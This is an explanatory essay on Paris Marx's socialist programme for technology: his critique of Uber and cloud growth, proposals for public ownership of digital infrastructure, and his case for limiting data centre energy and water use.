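# Paris Marx's socialist programme for technology and AI

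## Who Paris Marx is and what he means by technology for social need

Paris Marx is a Canadian technology critic, writer and podcast host. He argues that technology companies build what will please their investors, that much of it does little for the people who have to live with it, and that societies should decide democratically which technologies they want. He started writing about Uber and similar companies around 2015 and later took a master's degree in geography at McGill University. He told Rafael Grohmann in *The future of transportation beyond Silicon Valley* (2022) that his thesis on the tech industry's plans for transport grew into his first book, *Road to Nowhere* (2022). His second, *Hyperscale*, about the data centre boom, came out in October 2026.

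Marx's programme is spread across his two books, his newsletter Disconnect, many interviews, and "Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty", a December 2024 policy paper he wrote with several co-authors. He has also hosted a weekly podcast, Tech Won't Save Us, since April 2020. Most episodes are interviews with other people, and he does not necessarily endorse his guests' proposals.

### The diagnosis

Marx starts from finance. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power over the internet, a business known as the cloud. They run it from data centres, buildings full of servers, the largest of which the industry calls hyperscale. Computation, the processing work that chips do, uses electricity and hardware. In an interview with Konrad Bleyer-Simon, *Glimpses Into Another Tech* (2025), Marx argues that the constant need to raise shareholder value obliges these companies to expand their cloud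 business every year. They grow by selling more computation, so they have a reason to promote products that use a lot of it, such as generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request. On this account, the AI boom results partly from these companies' need for growth, regardless of what schools or hospitals might have asked for.

The same pressure also keeps some things from being built. Marx's main example is the car. In the Tech Won't Save Us episode *Tech Won't Fix the Transport System*, where the journalist Brian Merchant interviews him, he says that carmakers, parts suppliers, oil companies, road builders and property developers all backed the car in the early twentieth century. Far fewer companies stand to gain from a good bus network, because a collective system generates much less profit. When technology firms entered transport in the 2010s, he argues, they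 did not replace the car but added new layers from which they could extract money.

Marx told Bao-My Nguyen in *The false narrative of a good Silicon Valley* (2025) that for decades the media presented Facebook as connecting the world and Elon Musk as solving climate change. Behind such stories he sees what the critics Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron called the Californian ideology, a mixture of countercultural individualism and faith in free markets. He told Grohmann that this ideology is attractive because it lets everyone avoid politics by trusting new technology to deal with traffic or emissions, without asking how those problems arose. Zachary Loeb's review of the book, *Where We're Going, We'll Still Probably Need Roads*, quotes Marx's claim that techno-utopians filled the void once the political system "gave up on bold policies".

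Marx's historical precedent is the New York World's Fair of 1939, where General Motors showed visitors "Futurama", a model of a suburban future organised around the car. Much of that future arrived. In his 2023 abstract for a chapter of *Road to Nowhere*, Marx argues that the corporations did not predict this car-centred future but "made it a reality", with political leaders directing public resources towards it.

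The diagnosis gives a good reason to distrust profit as a guide to what is useful. It doesn't show that profitable things are useless, since a company can grow by making something that benefits people. Marx accepts this when he tells Bleyer-Simon it was good that the major companies opened the internet to people without much technical skill. He therefore needs a separate standard for distinguishing what is useful from what is merely profitable.

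### Social need

That standard is social need, meaning what people require to live well, as judged collectively, whether or not anyone can make money by supplying it. Marx tends to use the idea without defining it. He contrasts it with profit in phrases such as "social goals instead of private profit", from an article he wrote in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic.

The article *Nationalize Amazon* (2020) is his most concrete early use of the idea. Marx wanted the United States government to take over Amazon and merge it with the Postal Service. The combined body would deliver food staples and essential goods to every home, send prescriptions free of charge through Amazon's online pharmacy, and serve rural areas through post offices that private delivery firms would not find worth running. Amazon's cloud business would also come under public control, partly to stop it from helping oil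 and gas companies extract more fuel.

The case shows why need differs from market demand, which measures only what people can and will pay for. Someone who has just lost a job and cannot pay for groceries needs food but adds very little to the demand for it. Demand can also exist where need is hard to find, as with the most exclusive edition of the Apple Watch, which had buyers at $10,000. Marx criticised the watch in 2015 because of that edition's price, which he took as a sign that Apple was profiting from inequality.

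Consumer choice is different again, because consumers can only choose from what is on offer. Protean's review, *Transit Democracy* (2022), points out that in much of the United States, homes, shops and workplaces are too far apart to reach without a car. Residents can choose to buy a car, but other people made the decisions that left them so few alternatives, and no resident can buy a tram line. Marx makes a similar complaint about European Union rules that let people choose their browser or app store. He tells Bleyer-Simon that the big companies still dominate the market and need only adjust their practices slightly.

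Finally, Marx contrasts social need with the belief that social problems have technical fixes. In *Road to Nowhere*, he argues that executives and investors don't take the time to understand a problem, and instead make assumptions about it that justify "their preconceived solutions". He borrows the transit planner Jarrett Walker's term "elite projection" to describe how fortunate and influential people tend to assume that what suits them is good for society as a whole. One of his examples is the Amazon shop with no cashiers, where cameras track what each customer picks up so that nobody has to queue. But he tells Grohmann that customers need a smartphone, a data plan, an Amazon account and a credit card to get in. The shop removes a small nuisance for people who have all of these, but creates a barrier for everyone else.

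### Ride-hailing as a test case

Uber is the fullest example of Marx's argument. The company told cities that its app would reduce congestion, improve mobility and give drivers a decent income. Marx finds that it did none of these things. According to the book, as Loeb quotes it, the model "adds vehicles to the road and creates more traffic", because the app rewards drivers for working at peak times, when the streets are already full. Underserved districts did not really gain more ways of getting around. Marx says Uber subsidised drivers' pay at first to recruit them, then cut it. Uber and its allies later spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure, Proposition 22, which classed their workers as independent contractors without the rights of employees.

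Marx explains the outcome through the history of jitneys, informal taxis of the early motor age that carried passengers along set routes for about a nickel. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick liked to compare his company to them. He said powerful streetcar companies had regulators crush the jitneys, depriving America of shared transport. Marx gives a different account on Tech Won't Save Us. Jitney drivers worked alone and roughly at cost, while the streetcar companies they undercut paid taxes and had contracts that required them to maintain the streets and sometimes light them. When streetcar revenue fell, cities lost out, so they asked the jitneys to contribute as well, which the drivers could not afford. Uber faced the same kind of demand a hundred years later, but it had venture capital to cover its losses, a lobbying operation, and support from libertarian organisations that wanted the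 taxi trade deregulated.

This history matters for the concept of need because it undercuts the most natural defence of Uber, that people used it. Investors were subsidising the fares, so Uber's early popularity is poor evidence of what riders wanted at its real cost. But this argument does not account for riders who keep paying after the subsidy ends.

Marx wants to replace ride-hailing with better public transport and streets that give priority to pedestrians and cyclists. Protean reports that his models include Oslo, which encouraged cycling and improved its transit, and the "15-minute city" plan in Paris, which aims to put nearly everything residents need within fifteen minutes of home. He considers both imperfect and too small for the problem. He also warns that such improvements often benefit the wealthy and leave out the poor. The warning is fair, and it applies to his own proposal.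 A tram does little for a cleaner who finishes at three in the morning in a district with no night service, and who may well be one of Uber's customers. Marx needs to explain what a programme built on need would offer her.

Part of Marx's argument about self-driving cars has aged. In 2022 Marx told Grohmann that there were very few of them on the road, all in places with meticulously maintained streets, and that the promise of them had delayed real action on congestion and road deaths. By August 2025 a driverless taxi from Amazon's subsidiary Zoox was driving on the Las Vegas Strip. A photograph of it illustrates The Nation's listing of a podcast episode from that October, which still refers to a "driverless transport fantasy". The claim that the vehicles will not work is now weak. The better argument, that a driverless car takes up as much road as any other and that a city full of them is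 still built for cars, does not depend on their failing.

### How far he is a socialist

In *How I became a tech critic*, Marx calls himself a Luddite, after the English textile workers of the 1810s who broke machines that employers were using to undercut them. He recalls that he once thought technology could be "a tool for liberation" because, although it might serve capital for now, people could seize it later for the common good, but he no longer believes this.

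Marx explains why in his interview with Grohmann, where he does use the word "socialist", though to describe a society and not himself. He rejects the idea that "we just need to have socialist technology instead of capitalist technology" because, he says, some technologies have "embedded politics": companies developed them in ways that build capitalist economics into the foundations of society. A socialist society would inherit these technologies and have to roll them back. He does find some truth in the view, held by many on the left, that machines are tools that capitalists use for capitalist ends, and that the same machines would do good under a different economic system.

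This puts him on the more sceptical side of a current argument among socialists. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* criticises the tradition for treating technology as a "neutral kit" that better institutions can take over. That criticism does not fit Marx's stated view, but it comes closer to fitting his article on Amazon, in which he proposed repurposing the company's logistics and expected public ownership to correct the abuse of its workers. Amazon tracked those workers by the second and penalised them for missing targets. If that surveillance is part of how the warehouses achieve their speed, a new owner would inherit both. Marx's principle requires sorting technologies into those worth keeping and those to dismantle, but he gives Grohmann no test for doing so.

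Calling the programme socialist is therefore a reasonable judgement about its content. Marx wants public ownership of important infrastructure, regrets the decline of unions and other working-class organisations, and thinks private profit is the wrong basis for deciding what to build. But little of what he asks for requires the end of capitalism. In his interview with Bleyer-Simon, he offers public broadcasters, postal services and public banks as precedents, all of which exist in capitalist countries. He also wants tougher regulation so that alternative companies can compete with the giants.

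### Who decides

If we do not judge what people need by what they buy, somebody has to decide, and whoever decides may be wrong or overbearing. Suppose most people in a suburb have heard the case for buses and would still rather drive. Is driving then a need, or have they made a mistake?

Marx writes at the end of *Road to Nowhere* that technology should serve people "while ensuring power remains firmly in the hands of a democratic public". Lizzie O'Shea's review, *Reclaiming our cities* (2022), highlights his phrase the "organised public", which covers transit advocates, climate activists and residents' groups. Elsewhere he proposes public institutions with a mandate and enough money to develop technology for public benefit. He also argues that a century of living in cities built for cars should make people wary of any sweeping master plan from above.

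Marx says where the decision should be made but very little about how to make it. In these interviews he does not explain who would write an institution's mandate, how it would rank one need against another, or what would happen to a minority that wanted something the majority thought wasteful. He also does not directly answer the case of the suburb.

His history of the car does suggest an indirect one. By his account, many Americans fought the car, with funeral parades for dead children and church bells that tolled for each death, but they lost to a coalition of industries. Dutch campaigners fought a similar battle in the 1970s, under the name "Stop the Child Murder", and did much better, which is partly why bicycles now dominate Amsterdam. What people want today, then, partly reflects who won earlier fights, and it could change. That is a good reason to reopen the question of what they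 want, but a poor reason to overrule their answer, since a critic could dismiss almost any inconvenient preference in the same way. Awkwardly for this argument, Marx also notes that organised labour, itself an organised public, supported the car because the factories offered good union jobs.

Elite projection is a risk for critics as well as for billionaires. Marx tells Grohmann that he objects to shops without cashiers because he enjoys a little chat at the till, and that he liked such chats when he worked in similar jobs. But he admits that he can't speak for today's cashiers, saying "Maybe they hate it, I don't know". His uncertainty shows why a theory of need requires some way of finding out what people need.

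In *A New Economy Will Deliver Better Technology*, a September 2025 episode of Tech Won't Save Us, the Cornell scholar Aaron Benanav tried to explain in more detail how this could work. He described a "multi-criterial" economy, which pursues several aims at once and relies on democratic discussion. Benanav and his critics disagree even about what this involves. In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov quotes Benanav's complaint that he mistakenly took the scheme to require society to fix its values in advance and give each a weight. Morozov denies having read it that way. These are Benanav's ideas, not Marx's, but they give some sense of how much a full answer would have to cover.

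The criterion works best where people hardly disagree, as with food and medicine in a pandemic. Generative AI is a harder case because many people want it, but its data centres use electricity and water that others also use. Marx asks Bleyer-Simon whether the technology is "beneficial enough to justify all the resources it is claiming". Someone has to weigh what users gain against what everyone else gives up, and have the authority to act on the result.

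## Public and democratic ownership of digital infrastructure

Marx's answer to the question of authority is public ownership. A society that owned the data centres and software it relies on could decide how much to build and for what purpose. *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (Rikap, Durand et al., 2024) contains the most detailed plan for this. Marx is one of its five lead authors, with the economists Cecilia Rikap and Cédric Durand and the social scientists Edemilson Paraná and Paolo Gerbaudo. The group grew out of a letter opposing attempts by large technology companies to impose their products on Brazil's public sector. It wrote the paper in under two months, with contributions from more than 40 people and organisations, so Marx may not support every part of it equally strongly.

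The paper defines digital sovereignty as a political community's ability to control the digital technologies that its democracy, economy and society depend on. It treats this control as a matter of degree. Its plan covers the whole digital stack, meaning the layers behind a digital service, from undersea cables and data centres to software, platforms and the rules that govern them.

### The layers of the public stack

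Data centres come at the bottom. Non-profit international consortia would run them and rent out storage and processing power, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do now. Under the proposal, the expertise would ideally be brought together by a United Nations agency modelled on the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates the world's mail. Until governments can agree on that, regional groups of countries could start.

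These machines would run shared platforms, such as a public search engine and public online marketplaces, and AI models held in common. New public institutions, with representatives of both the state and civil society, would govern them. The right scale depends on the service. A shopping platform could be local, to support nearby businesses and cut transport, while a platform for health data could be national or regional.

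Private companies could still sell software that runs on the public machines, through a public marketplace. Rikap's own later paper, *A Progressive Roadmap for Expanding European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), explains why the marketplace matters. Thousands of firms sell their software through the big clouds, on terms that Amazon, Microsoft or Google set. Even Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which develop AI models on their own processors, depend on those clouds to sell the models as a service. If a government built only data centres, the three companies would still control how software is sold.

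Governments would buy their digital services from the public marketplace and end their contracts with the big technology companies as soon as the law allowed. They would use free software, which anyone may inspect and modify, and pay to develop it where none yet exists.

The proposed public research agency, international or regional, would set its own agenda and take no private money. It would try to hire people back from the technology companies, and governments would fund specialist training for people who commit to long-term public work. Rikap cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, as one inspiration, but wants many more social scientists on the staff.

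Much of the money would come from taxes on large digital companies. One would apply to their total revenue in each country where they operate, because many of them are tax residents of places with low rates. Another would apply to what they earn from data they collect for free. States would also hold a "golden share" in the most important digital companies, a share that can outvote all the others in certain circumstances.

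The 2024 paper gives little detail on governance beyond the principle of joint representation. Rikap goes further, proposing a governing body for each public institution, with seats for trade unions, independent civil society groups, the research agency and the governments that contribute. Members would leave at different times so that experience is passed on. She does not say how many votes each group would have, which would matter in a dispute between, for example, the unions and the contributing governments.

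### A hospital's records

Rikap and colleagues mention data sharing among public hospitals as one use of the stack. They don't work through the example, but under their plan it would go roughly as follows. Suppose a patient has a scan in one city and later arrives at an emergency department in another. Both hospitals keep their records in data centres that the consortium runs. A national or regional public body operates the platform that lets the second hospital see the scan. That hospital analyses the scan with a program it bought from a private firm through the public marketplace.

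That firm would have to give the public sector all the data it gathered while providing the service, in an editable format. The hospital could then change supplier without losing its archive. The research agency could study the pooled records, for instance to follow an epidemic. Rikap would have the hospitals anonymise the records first, and would require that patients be told clearly who may use their data and for what. She argues that a market in which people sold their data individually would never produce as large a pool.

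The aim is to stop private companies from using the records to promote further privatisation of healthcare. Loss of control over such data is a real problem, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2025) gives Kenya's national health systems and patient records as an example. But the plan does not specify who would be responsible if the exchange failed overnight, or what level of service the hospital could demand.

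The hospital would also depend on American technology. Rikap thinks Europe is unlikely to catch up soon with Nvidia in designing AI chips or with Taiwan's TSMC in making them, and suggests that public bodies buy chips together to get better terms. Still, a foreign government would find it harder to disable a chip already in the hospital than to cut off a service that runs on someone else's servers.

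### From the post office to a public cloud

Marx had been working towards these ideas since 2020. In his article on nationalising Amazon, he proposed that each country's postal service take over the local Amazon platform, with the Universal Postal Union coordinating between them. The 2024 paper cites the Union as a precedent for international cooperation.

A few weeks later, in Jacobin's *Build Socialism Through the Post Office*, Marx proposed expanding the services of the US post office, which the public already owned. It had run a savings bank from 1911 to 1967, and 17,000 of its branches were in postcodes with one bank branch or none. Marx wanted it to offer banking again, then broadband, and then software: a payments system, a social network without advertising, and replacements for Microsoft Office and Google's services. People could try the software and learn to use it at post offices.

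For the software, Marx borrowed a plan for a British Digital Cooperative from the writer Dan Hind. The public would control it "through random selection, election, and general participation". This is more specific about how ordinary people would take part than anything in the 2024 paper. Random selection would also bring in people who never attend meetings, which would help identify what the less vocal members of a community need.

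By 2025 he was writing about Canada, where the federal government was choosing a supplier for a 25-year cloud contract from a shortlist of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Prime Minister Mark Carney had promised to review the process. In an article for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, *Canada should build public cloud infrastructure*, Marx argued against simply giving the work to Canadian companies, because a private Canadian cloud would face the same pressure to raise prices and sell customers services they did not need. He wanted a state-owned Crown corporation to build only what the government required.

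In *Every Data Centre Is a US Military Base*, Marx (2026) also proposes a public agency to develop replacements for Microsoft 365 in government offices and Google Classroom in schools, largely by adapting existing open-source tools. Some development could take place in communities, on a model similar to public libraries.

His method has changed since 2020, when he preferred taking over Amazon to "trying to build a public alternative from scratch in record time". That was advice for an emergency, and no Canadian government could nationalise Amazon. But the change gives up the main advantage of nationalisation, which is that the warehouses, servers and staff already exist.

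### The case for public ownership

The first of the argument's four premises is that digital services are essential. Marx illustrates this with the case of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him in February 2025. A Microsoft executive later told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee it would be able to refuse American requests for data it stored in Europe. These events show that depending on American companies is dangerous, but on their own they justify switching to any supplier outside American control, including a private one.

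Marx's case for public ownership depends on the premise that markets concentrate these services in a few hands. Rikap and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control almost 70 per cent of the cloud market. They argue that some services are natural monopolies, meaning that one provider can do the job more efficiently than several. Search is their best example, because every query helps improve the results, and a newcomer with few users cannot catch up. The argument is weaker for office software or data storage, where customers mostly stay because leaving is expensive and difficult. Rules that made switching easier could help there.

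The third premise is that regulation leaves the companies' power in place. In Jacobin, Marx argued that if governments broke up the giants, network effects would create new monopolies, because people join the network their friends already use. Rikap adds that separated companies can keep cooperating, as Alibaba and its former affiliate Ant Group do in China by combining their data. Marx told Bleyer-Simon that Europe's main privacy law concentrates too much on individual rights and too little on reducing the total amount of data companies collect.

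The authors also support regulation, and would undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, for example. The campaign coalition People vs Big Tech also wants both tougher competition law and public infrastructure, but puts break-ups first. The case for public ownership is harder to make against utility regulation, which would leave a search engine in private hands and set strict rules for its advertising. Rikap and colleagues mention this option but prefer a public service because search is so central to society. That is equally a reason to regulate a private search engine strictly.

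Decentralised apps are another alternative. They run on many independent servers, so no single company controls the network. Marx told Bleyer-Simon that there are good examples, but that many people avoid them because they take more technical skill. Open Future's *Public Money, Public Platforms?* instead argues that public money should go to networks that can exchange messages and data with each other, because a central public platform that people cannot leave without losing their contacts would repeat the faults of private ones. The disagreement is limited, since the 2024 paper also calls for open protocols, and public money could pay to make decentralised apps easier to use.

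The Ideas Letter argues that public ownership should involve more than a change of owner. It imagines cities, cooperatives and social movements running their own AI projects and learning what they value by using them. Marx's library-style development would leave room for this, but a single international cloud with one standard set of platforms might not.

The last premise, that public bodies can do better, has the least support. In Jacobin, Marx points to the more than nine hundred American communities with municipal or cooperative broadband, which is cheaper and typically faster than private broadband. This is good evidence for public and cooperative ownership of broadband networks, but a search engine or an office suite needs constant redesign, and freeing its developers from shareholders does not make them good at redesigning it.

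Rikap wants governments to buy digital services only through the public stack. This would guarantee demand, but it could also make poor service more likely. If a hospital's new records system turned out to be slow, its managers could not buy a replacement elsewhere. She suggests starting with one sector, such as healthcare or education, which would limit the harm while the developers learned.

The American post office is also an awkward model because governments can withhold funding from it. Marx writes that the government had gradually reduced the post office's subsidies since 1970, and that Donald Trump personally blocked $25 billion of pandemic aid. A hostile government could do the same to a public cloud. Rikap thinks that sharing control among countries would make the stack harder for any one government to dismantle, a protection that a purely Canadian Crown corporation would lack.

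### EuroStack and the cost

Rikap and colleagues give no total cost for their plan. The nearest estimate is for the European digital infrastructure plan in *EuroStack*, which Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025) wrote for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The foundation puts the investment at around €300 billion over roughly a decade. Half of it should come by 2030, according to TelecomTV's *Europe aims for digital independence with EuroStack*.

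European budgets fall far short of the estimate. CERRE's *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (2025) notes that the European Commission's proposed Competitiveness Fund would give about €55 billion to digital leadership, less than a fifth of the estimate. By the 2024 paper's reasoning, taxes and cost-sharing between countries can close such a gap. But a tax on the big companies' revenue brings in less as governments move their spending away from those companies, so it cannot be the only long-term source of money.

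A less ambitious project would also cost less. *Get over your X*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, recommends that Europe build "just enough" capacity in space, chips, cloud computing and AI to escape its dependence, rather than a complete system of its own. Marx has a different reason to expect lower costs. He thinks societies need less computation than tech companies sell them.

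The two plans have overlapping aims, and Fausto Gernone, a lead author of the EuroStack report, also contributed to the 2024 paper. The plans differ over ownership. The campaign, also called EuroStack, describes itself as a European industrial policy initiative and wants public bodies to "Buy European". A European cloud company with private shareholders would fit that policy, but in Marx's view it would have the same incentives as Amazon.

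### Surveillance and weak international institutions

A public stack could make it easier for the state to access people's searches, payments and medical records. One of Rikap and colleagues' main proposals is to guard against this through institutions that no single government controls and an enforceable international agreement against using digital technology for surveillance, at home or abroad. People would also choose when their data moved from one service to another, and public education would help them defend their rights.

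Marx also told Bleyer-Simon that private companies had built "probably the most comprehensive surveillance apparatus in history", which intelligence agencies then used. In *Why we must reclaim digital sovereignty*, published in his newsletter Disconnect, he complains that debates about technology often treat government as an inherent threat and excuse corporations.

He is right that private ownership offers poor protection, but that doesn't mean public ownership offers more. A company can challenge a government's demand for data in court, while a public agency may find it harder to refuse a ministry that funds it. International control helps least with the hospital records, because a national body could run that platform. Requiring contractors to give the public sector all the data they collect would increase the amount the state holds. Encrypting the records with keys that only the hospitals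 held would reduce the danger, whoever owned the servers, but the authors do not discuss it.

Membership is another difficulty. The authors deny that Western governments have any right to decide which states may pursue digital sovereignty. This position is consistent, but it could bring governments that spy on their own citizens into the bodies meant to prevent spying. In *From Digital Sovereignty to Digital Agency*, Kapur warns that digital sovereignty can undermine the autonomy it promises, and would recognise the rights of individuals and communities alongside those of states.

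The authors admit that the United Nations may be too weak to coordinate this system. They say its 2024 Digital Compact failed to address countries' dependence because of lobbying by technology companies and their home governments. They would therefore begin with regional alliances, a digital version of the Non-Aligned Movement, or any coalition of willing governments. Smaller groups are easier to form, but each member pays more and has fewer partners to stop it from abusing the system.

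### The Sanders fund

In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a different kind of public ownership. His bill, which his office described in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, would require the largest AI companies to give a public fund 50 per cent of their stock, worth an estimated $7 trillion, as a one-time tax. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's voting shares to block harmful decisions. A 5 per cent dividend could pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

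The 2024 paper proposes new public services, while Sanders would make the public part-owner of companies that remain commercial. His plan would give the public influence over the leading AI developers, which a public cloud in Canada would not. But if the companies' need for growth is the problem, as Marx thinks, the dividend would give every American a reason to want that growth. A golden share would avoid this because it is meant to give the public control without making its income depend on the share.

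The World Socialist Web Site's *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (2026) similarly argues that the fund would give the government a stake in propping up the companies' speculative valuations. Sanders's office responds to a narrower worry, saying that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. That protects the federal budget, but not the dividend. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

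### What governments had done by 2026

Sobowale (2026) reports in *America Doesn't Need to Invade Canada. It Has Our Data* that the French government will stop using Zoom, Microsoft Teams and other American video-call services by 2027 and switch to the French-based Visio. Austria, Germany and Switzerland are also looking for alternatives.

In Canada, Carney announced a sovereign cloud in September 2025. QOSHE's *Canada's digital sovereignty debate overlooks software risks* (2026) notes that Microsoft has pledged $7.5 billion over two years for AI infrastructure there. Marx thinks Carney is moving in the right direction, but warns that Canadian technology executives want to use digital sovereignty to get subsidies and contracts for themselves.

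The European Union has the largest plans. On 3 June 2026 the Commission published a package that includes the Cloud and AI Development Act. The act aims to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) finds that the act would steer some public purchasing away from the American giants but contains no explicit duty to buy European, because the EU wants to avoid American retaliation. At publication, the act still needed approval from Parliament and the member states' governments.

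Most of the package is closer to EuroStack than to Marx's programme. Computer Weekly reports that it includes a fund to give European technology firms grants and equity investment. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* lists a target of €200 billion for data centres by 2036, which depends on public money attracting private capital. Open-source software, which Marx's public agency would build on, would get €2 billion over seven years.

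## Limits on computation and energy use

A government that owned its data centres would still have to decide how many to build. Marx thinks it should build far fewer than technology companies want. He made the case in early 2024 in *AI is fueling a data center boom. It must be stopped*, which the New Zealand magazine North & South reprinted that March as *Power Hungry*. Later that year he developed it into Data Vampires, a four-part podcast series that Tech Won't Save Us repeated in autumn 2026 as *Data Vampires Redux*. The series led to *Hyperscale*.

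In *Why I wrote Hyperscale*, Marx calls development on this scale "inherently unsustainable". He reasons that cloud companies must sell more computation every year, and that supplying it takes electricity, water and minerals from everyone else. He also argues that the resulting products do not justify using these resources, and that a better society would need far less computation.

### Why the data centres multiply

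In *Power Hungry*, Marx traces the cloud companies' need to keep selling more computation to 2006, when Amazon began renting servers to businesses that had previously bought their own. He thinks the results include AI tools sold to companies that don't need them, constant data collection, and software full of unnecessary features and trackers. He also sees the influence of a common industry belief that more computation is itself progress.

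A hyperscale data centre usually covers more than 10,000 square feet and holds over 5,000 servers, though many are far larger. The number worldwide rose from 597 at the end of 2020, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled half of them, to 926 by mid-2023. Virginia alone had about 150 in 2025, as Marx (2026) reports in *What's It Like Inside a Data Center?*, an essay adapted from the book. He visited the town of Ashburn and saw a Microsoft facility across a neighbourhood lake.

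The incentive to sell computation, like any profit motive, doesn't prove that the product is useless. Better evidence for Marx comes from the AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, which cites the consultancy Bain's estimate that the AI build-out will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to be profitable. Companies are building ahead of proven demand. But if that revenue never arrives, investors will stop the boom without legislation. The notes to *Too Much Computer* (2026), a podcast episode about the book, predict that an "overinflated bubble" will burst.

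### Electricity

In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas-fired power plants for a single Meta data centre, according to *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026). The Stratos Project, a planned complex of about 60 buildings in rural Utah, would use an estimated nine gigawatts. That is twice the electricity the whole state now uses, according to Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*.

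Marx told Democracy Now! (2026) that companies which presented themselves as climate leaders in 2019 and 2020 have abandoned their targets, and that some now build gas plants on site because they cannot connect to the grid. Daly reports in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that technology companies have agreed to build or buy new power sources for their data centres and to pay for infrastructure upgrades. If they keep that promise, nearby households should have lower bills, but companies that use gas to meet it will still add to emissions.

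The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the site's computing equipment had a power capacity of 946 megawatts. Drawing that much power all year would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. This figure leaves out cooling and assumes that no chips sit idle, so actual use could be higher or lower.

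The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of global electricity. One site like this would therefore use a fiftieth of that total. The agency projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses and just under 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

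Those are modest shares for an industry that Marx's publisher describes as pushing the planet "past its breaking point". Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* points out that heating buildings, which causes 10 per cent of global carbon emissions, far exceeds AI's energy use, and that heat pumps running on renewable power could cut those emissions fivefold. Marx's case is stronger on the speed of growth and on particular places, such as Northern Virginia. In *What's the problem with AI?*, his Irish interviewer says that data centres use about 20 per cent of the country's energy. That figure is right for Ireland's metered electricity but not for its total energy use, and it is still a very large share for one industry.

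### Water and minerals

The dispute over water is partly about scale. The introduction to Marx's 2025 essay *The True Cost of AI* describes hyperscale facilities that consume "millions of gallons of water per day". In *The Data-Center Panic Is Overblown*, Elias Wachtel of The Atlantic includes water among the fears he considers exaggerated.

National figures favour Wachtel. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023. That is about 48 million gallons a day across thousands of sites, so very few can have used millions of gallons a day each. US public water systems withdrew about 39 billion gallons a day in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey.

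But a national average can obscure heavy use of local water supplies. In The Dalles, a small Oregon city that Marx cites as an early warning, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the municipal water supply in 2021, The Oregonian reported. The laboratory also estimated that generating electricity for data centres consumed about twelve times as much water as the buildings did. An operator can save water on site by using air conditioning, but this takes more electricity and so may shift the water use to a power station elsewhere. Each proposed site therefore needs its own figures for on-site water and electricity use.

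Minerals get less attention. Marx says in *What's the problem with AI?* that companies run servers so hard that they wear out much sooner than personal computers, and that operators won't disclose what proportion of the parts they recycle. The mining often takes place in poorer countries, far from where decisions about the data centre are made.

### Efficiency, clean power and sufficiency

The industry usually replies that better chips and cleaner electricity will solve the problem, but chip efficiency would have to improve much faster than it was improving in 2024 to keep new AI chips' energy use flat. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2024, Epoch found that the computation leading AI chips do per unit of energy was rising by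 about 40 per cent a year. At those rates, the electricity that new chips need would rise by nearly 80 per cent a year. Total data centre demand grows more slowly because much of it comes from older equipment and ordinary cloud services.

Suppose the operator of the 8.3-terawatt-hour site replaced all its chips with ones that were 40 per cent more efficient. If the site also did 2.5 times as much computation, its consumption would rise to almost 15 terawatt-hours. If the amount of computation stayed the same, consumption would fall to about six. Both cases involve efficiency, which means using less energy for each unit of computation, but only the second involves sufficiency, which means limiting the computation itself.

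Clean power reduces the climate harm from the remaining electricity use. Wind and solar farms could supply all 15 terawatt-hours, but until the grid is clean, they would often do more good by replacing coal and gas elsewhere.

Marx doubts that efficiency alone will reduce total computation. He notes that Nvidia and Microsoft expect demand for generative AI to increase as it becomes cheaper to run, so that total computation keeps growing. The companies use this forecast to reassure investors, but it also supports his argument for a limit.

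Sufficiency is central to degrowth, a planned, democratic reduction of resource use in rich economies that aims for well-being instead of growth. The economic anthropologist Jason Hickel explained the idea to Marx in *How Degrowth Will Reshape Technology*, a June 2024 episode of Tech Won't Save Us. Hickel would cut production that uses a lot of energy and does little for well-being, such as SUVs, private jets and fast fashion, while expanding public transport, healthcare and housing. At one point he lists AI alongside cruise ships and private jets. Poor countries would use more energy and materials than they do now.

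Marx uses the word "degrowth" freely in the conversation, says that Hickel's writing on technology "really resonated" with him, and agrees with Hickel on almost every point, but he doesn't call himself a degrowth advocate. The label fits his views on computation well. However, he makes the narrower case for fewer data centres without committing himself to a smaller economy, and a reader who wants growth could accept that case.

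### What AI is good for

All of this depends on how useful the computation is. In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI* (The Nation, July 2026), Marx writes that the productivity gains AI companies promised "are not materializing" and that businesses are cutting back because they see no return. He gives no figures for either claim. He also repeats the author Ted Chiang's description of chatbots as "autocomplete on steroids", which is about how they produce text and doesn't settle how useful that text is.

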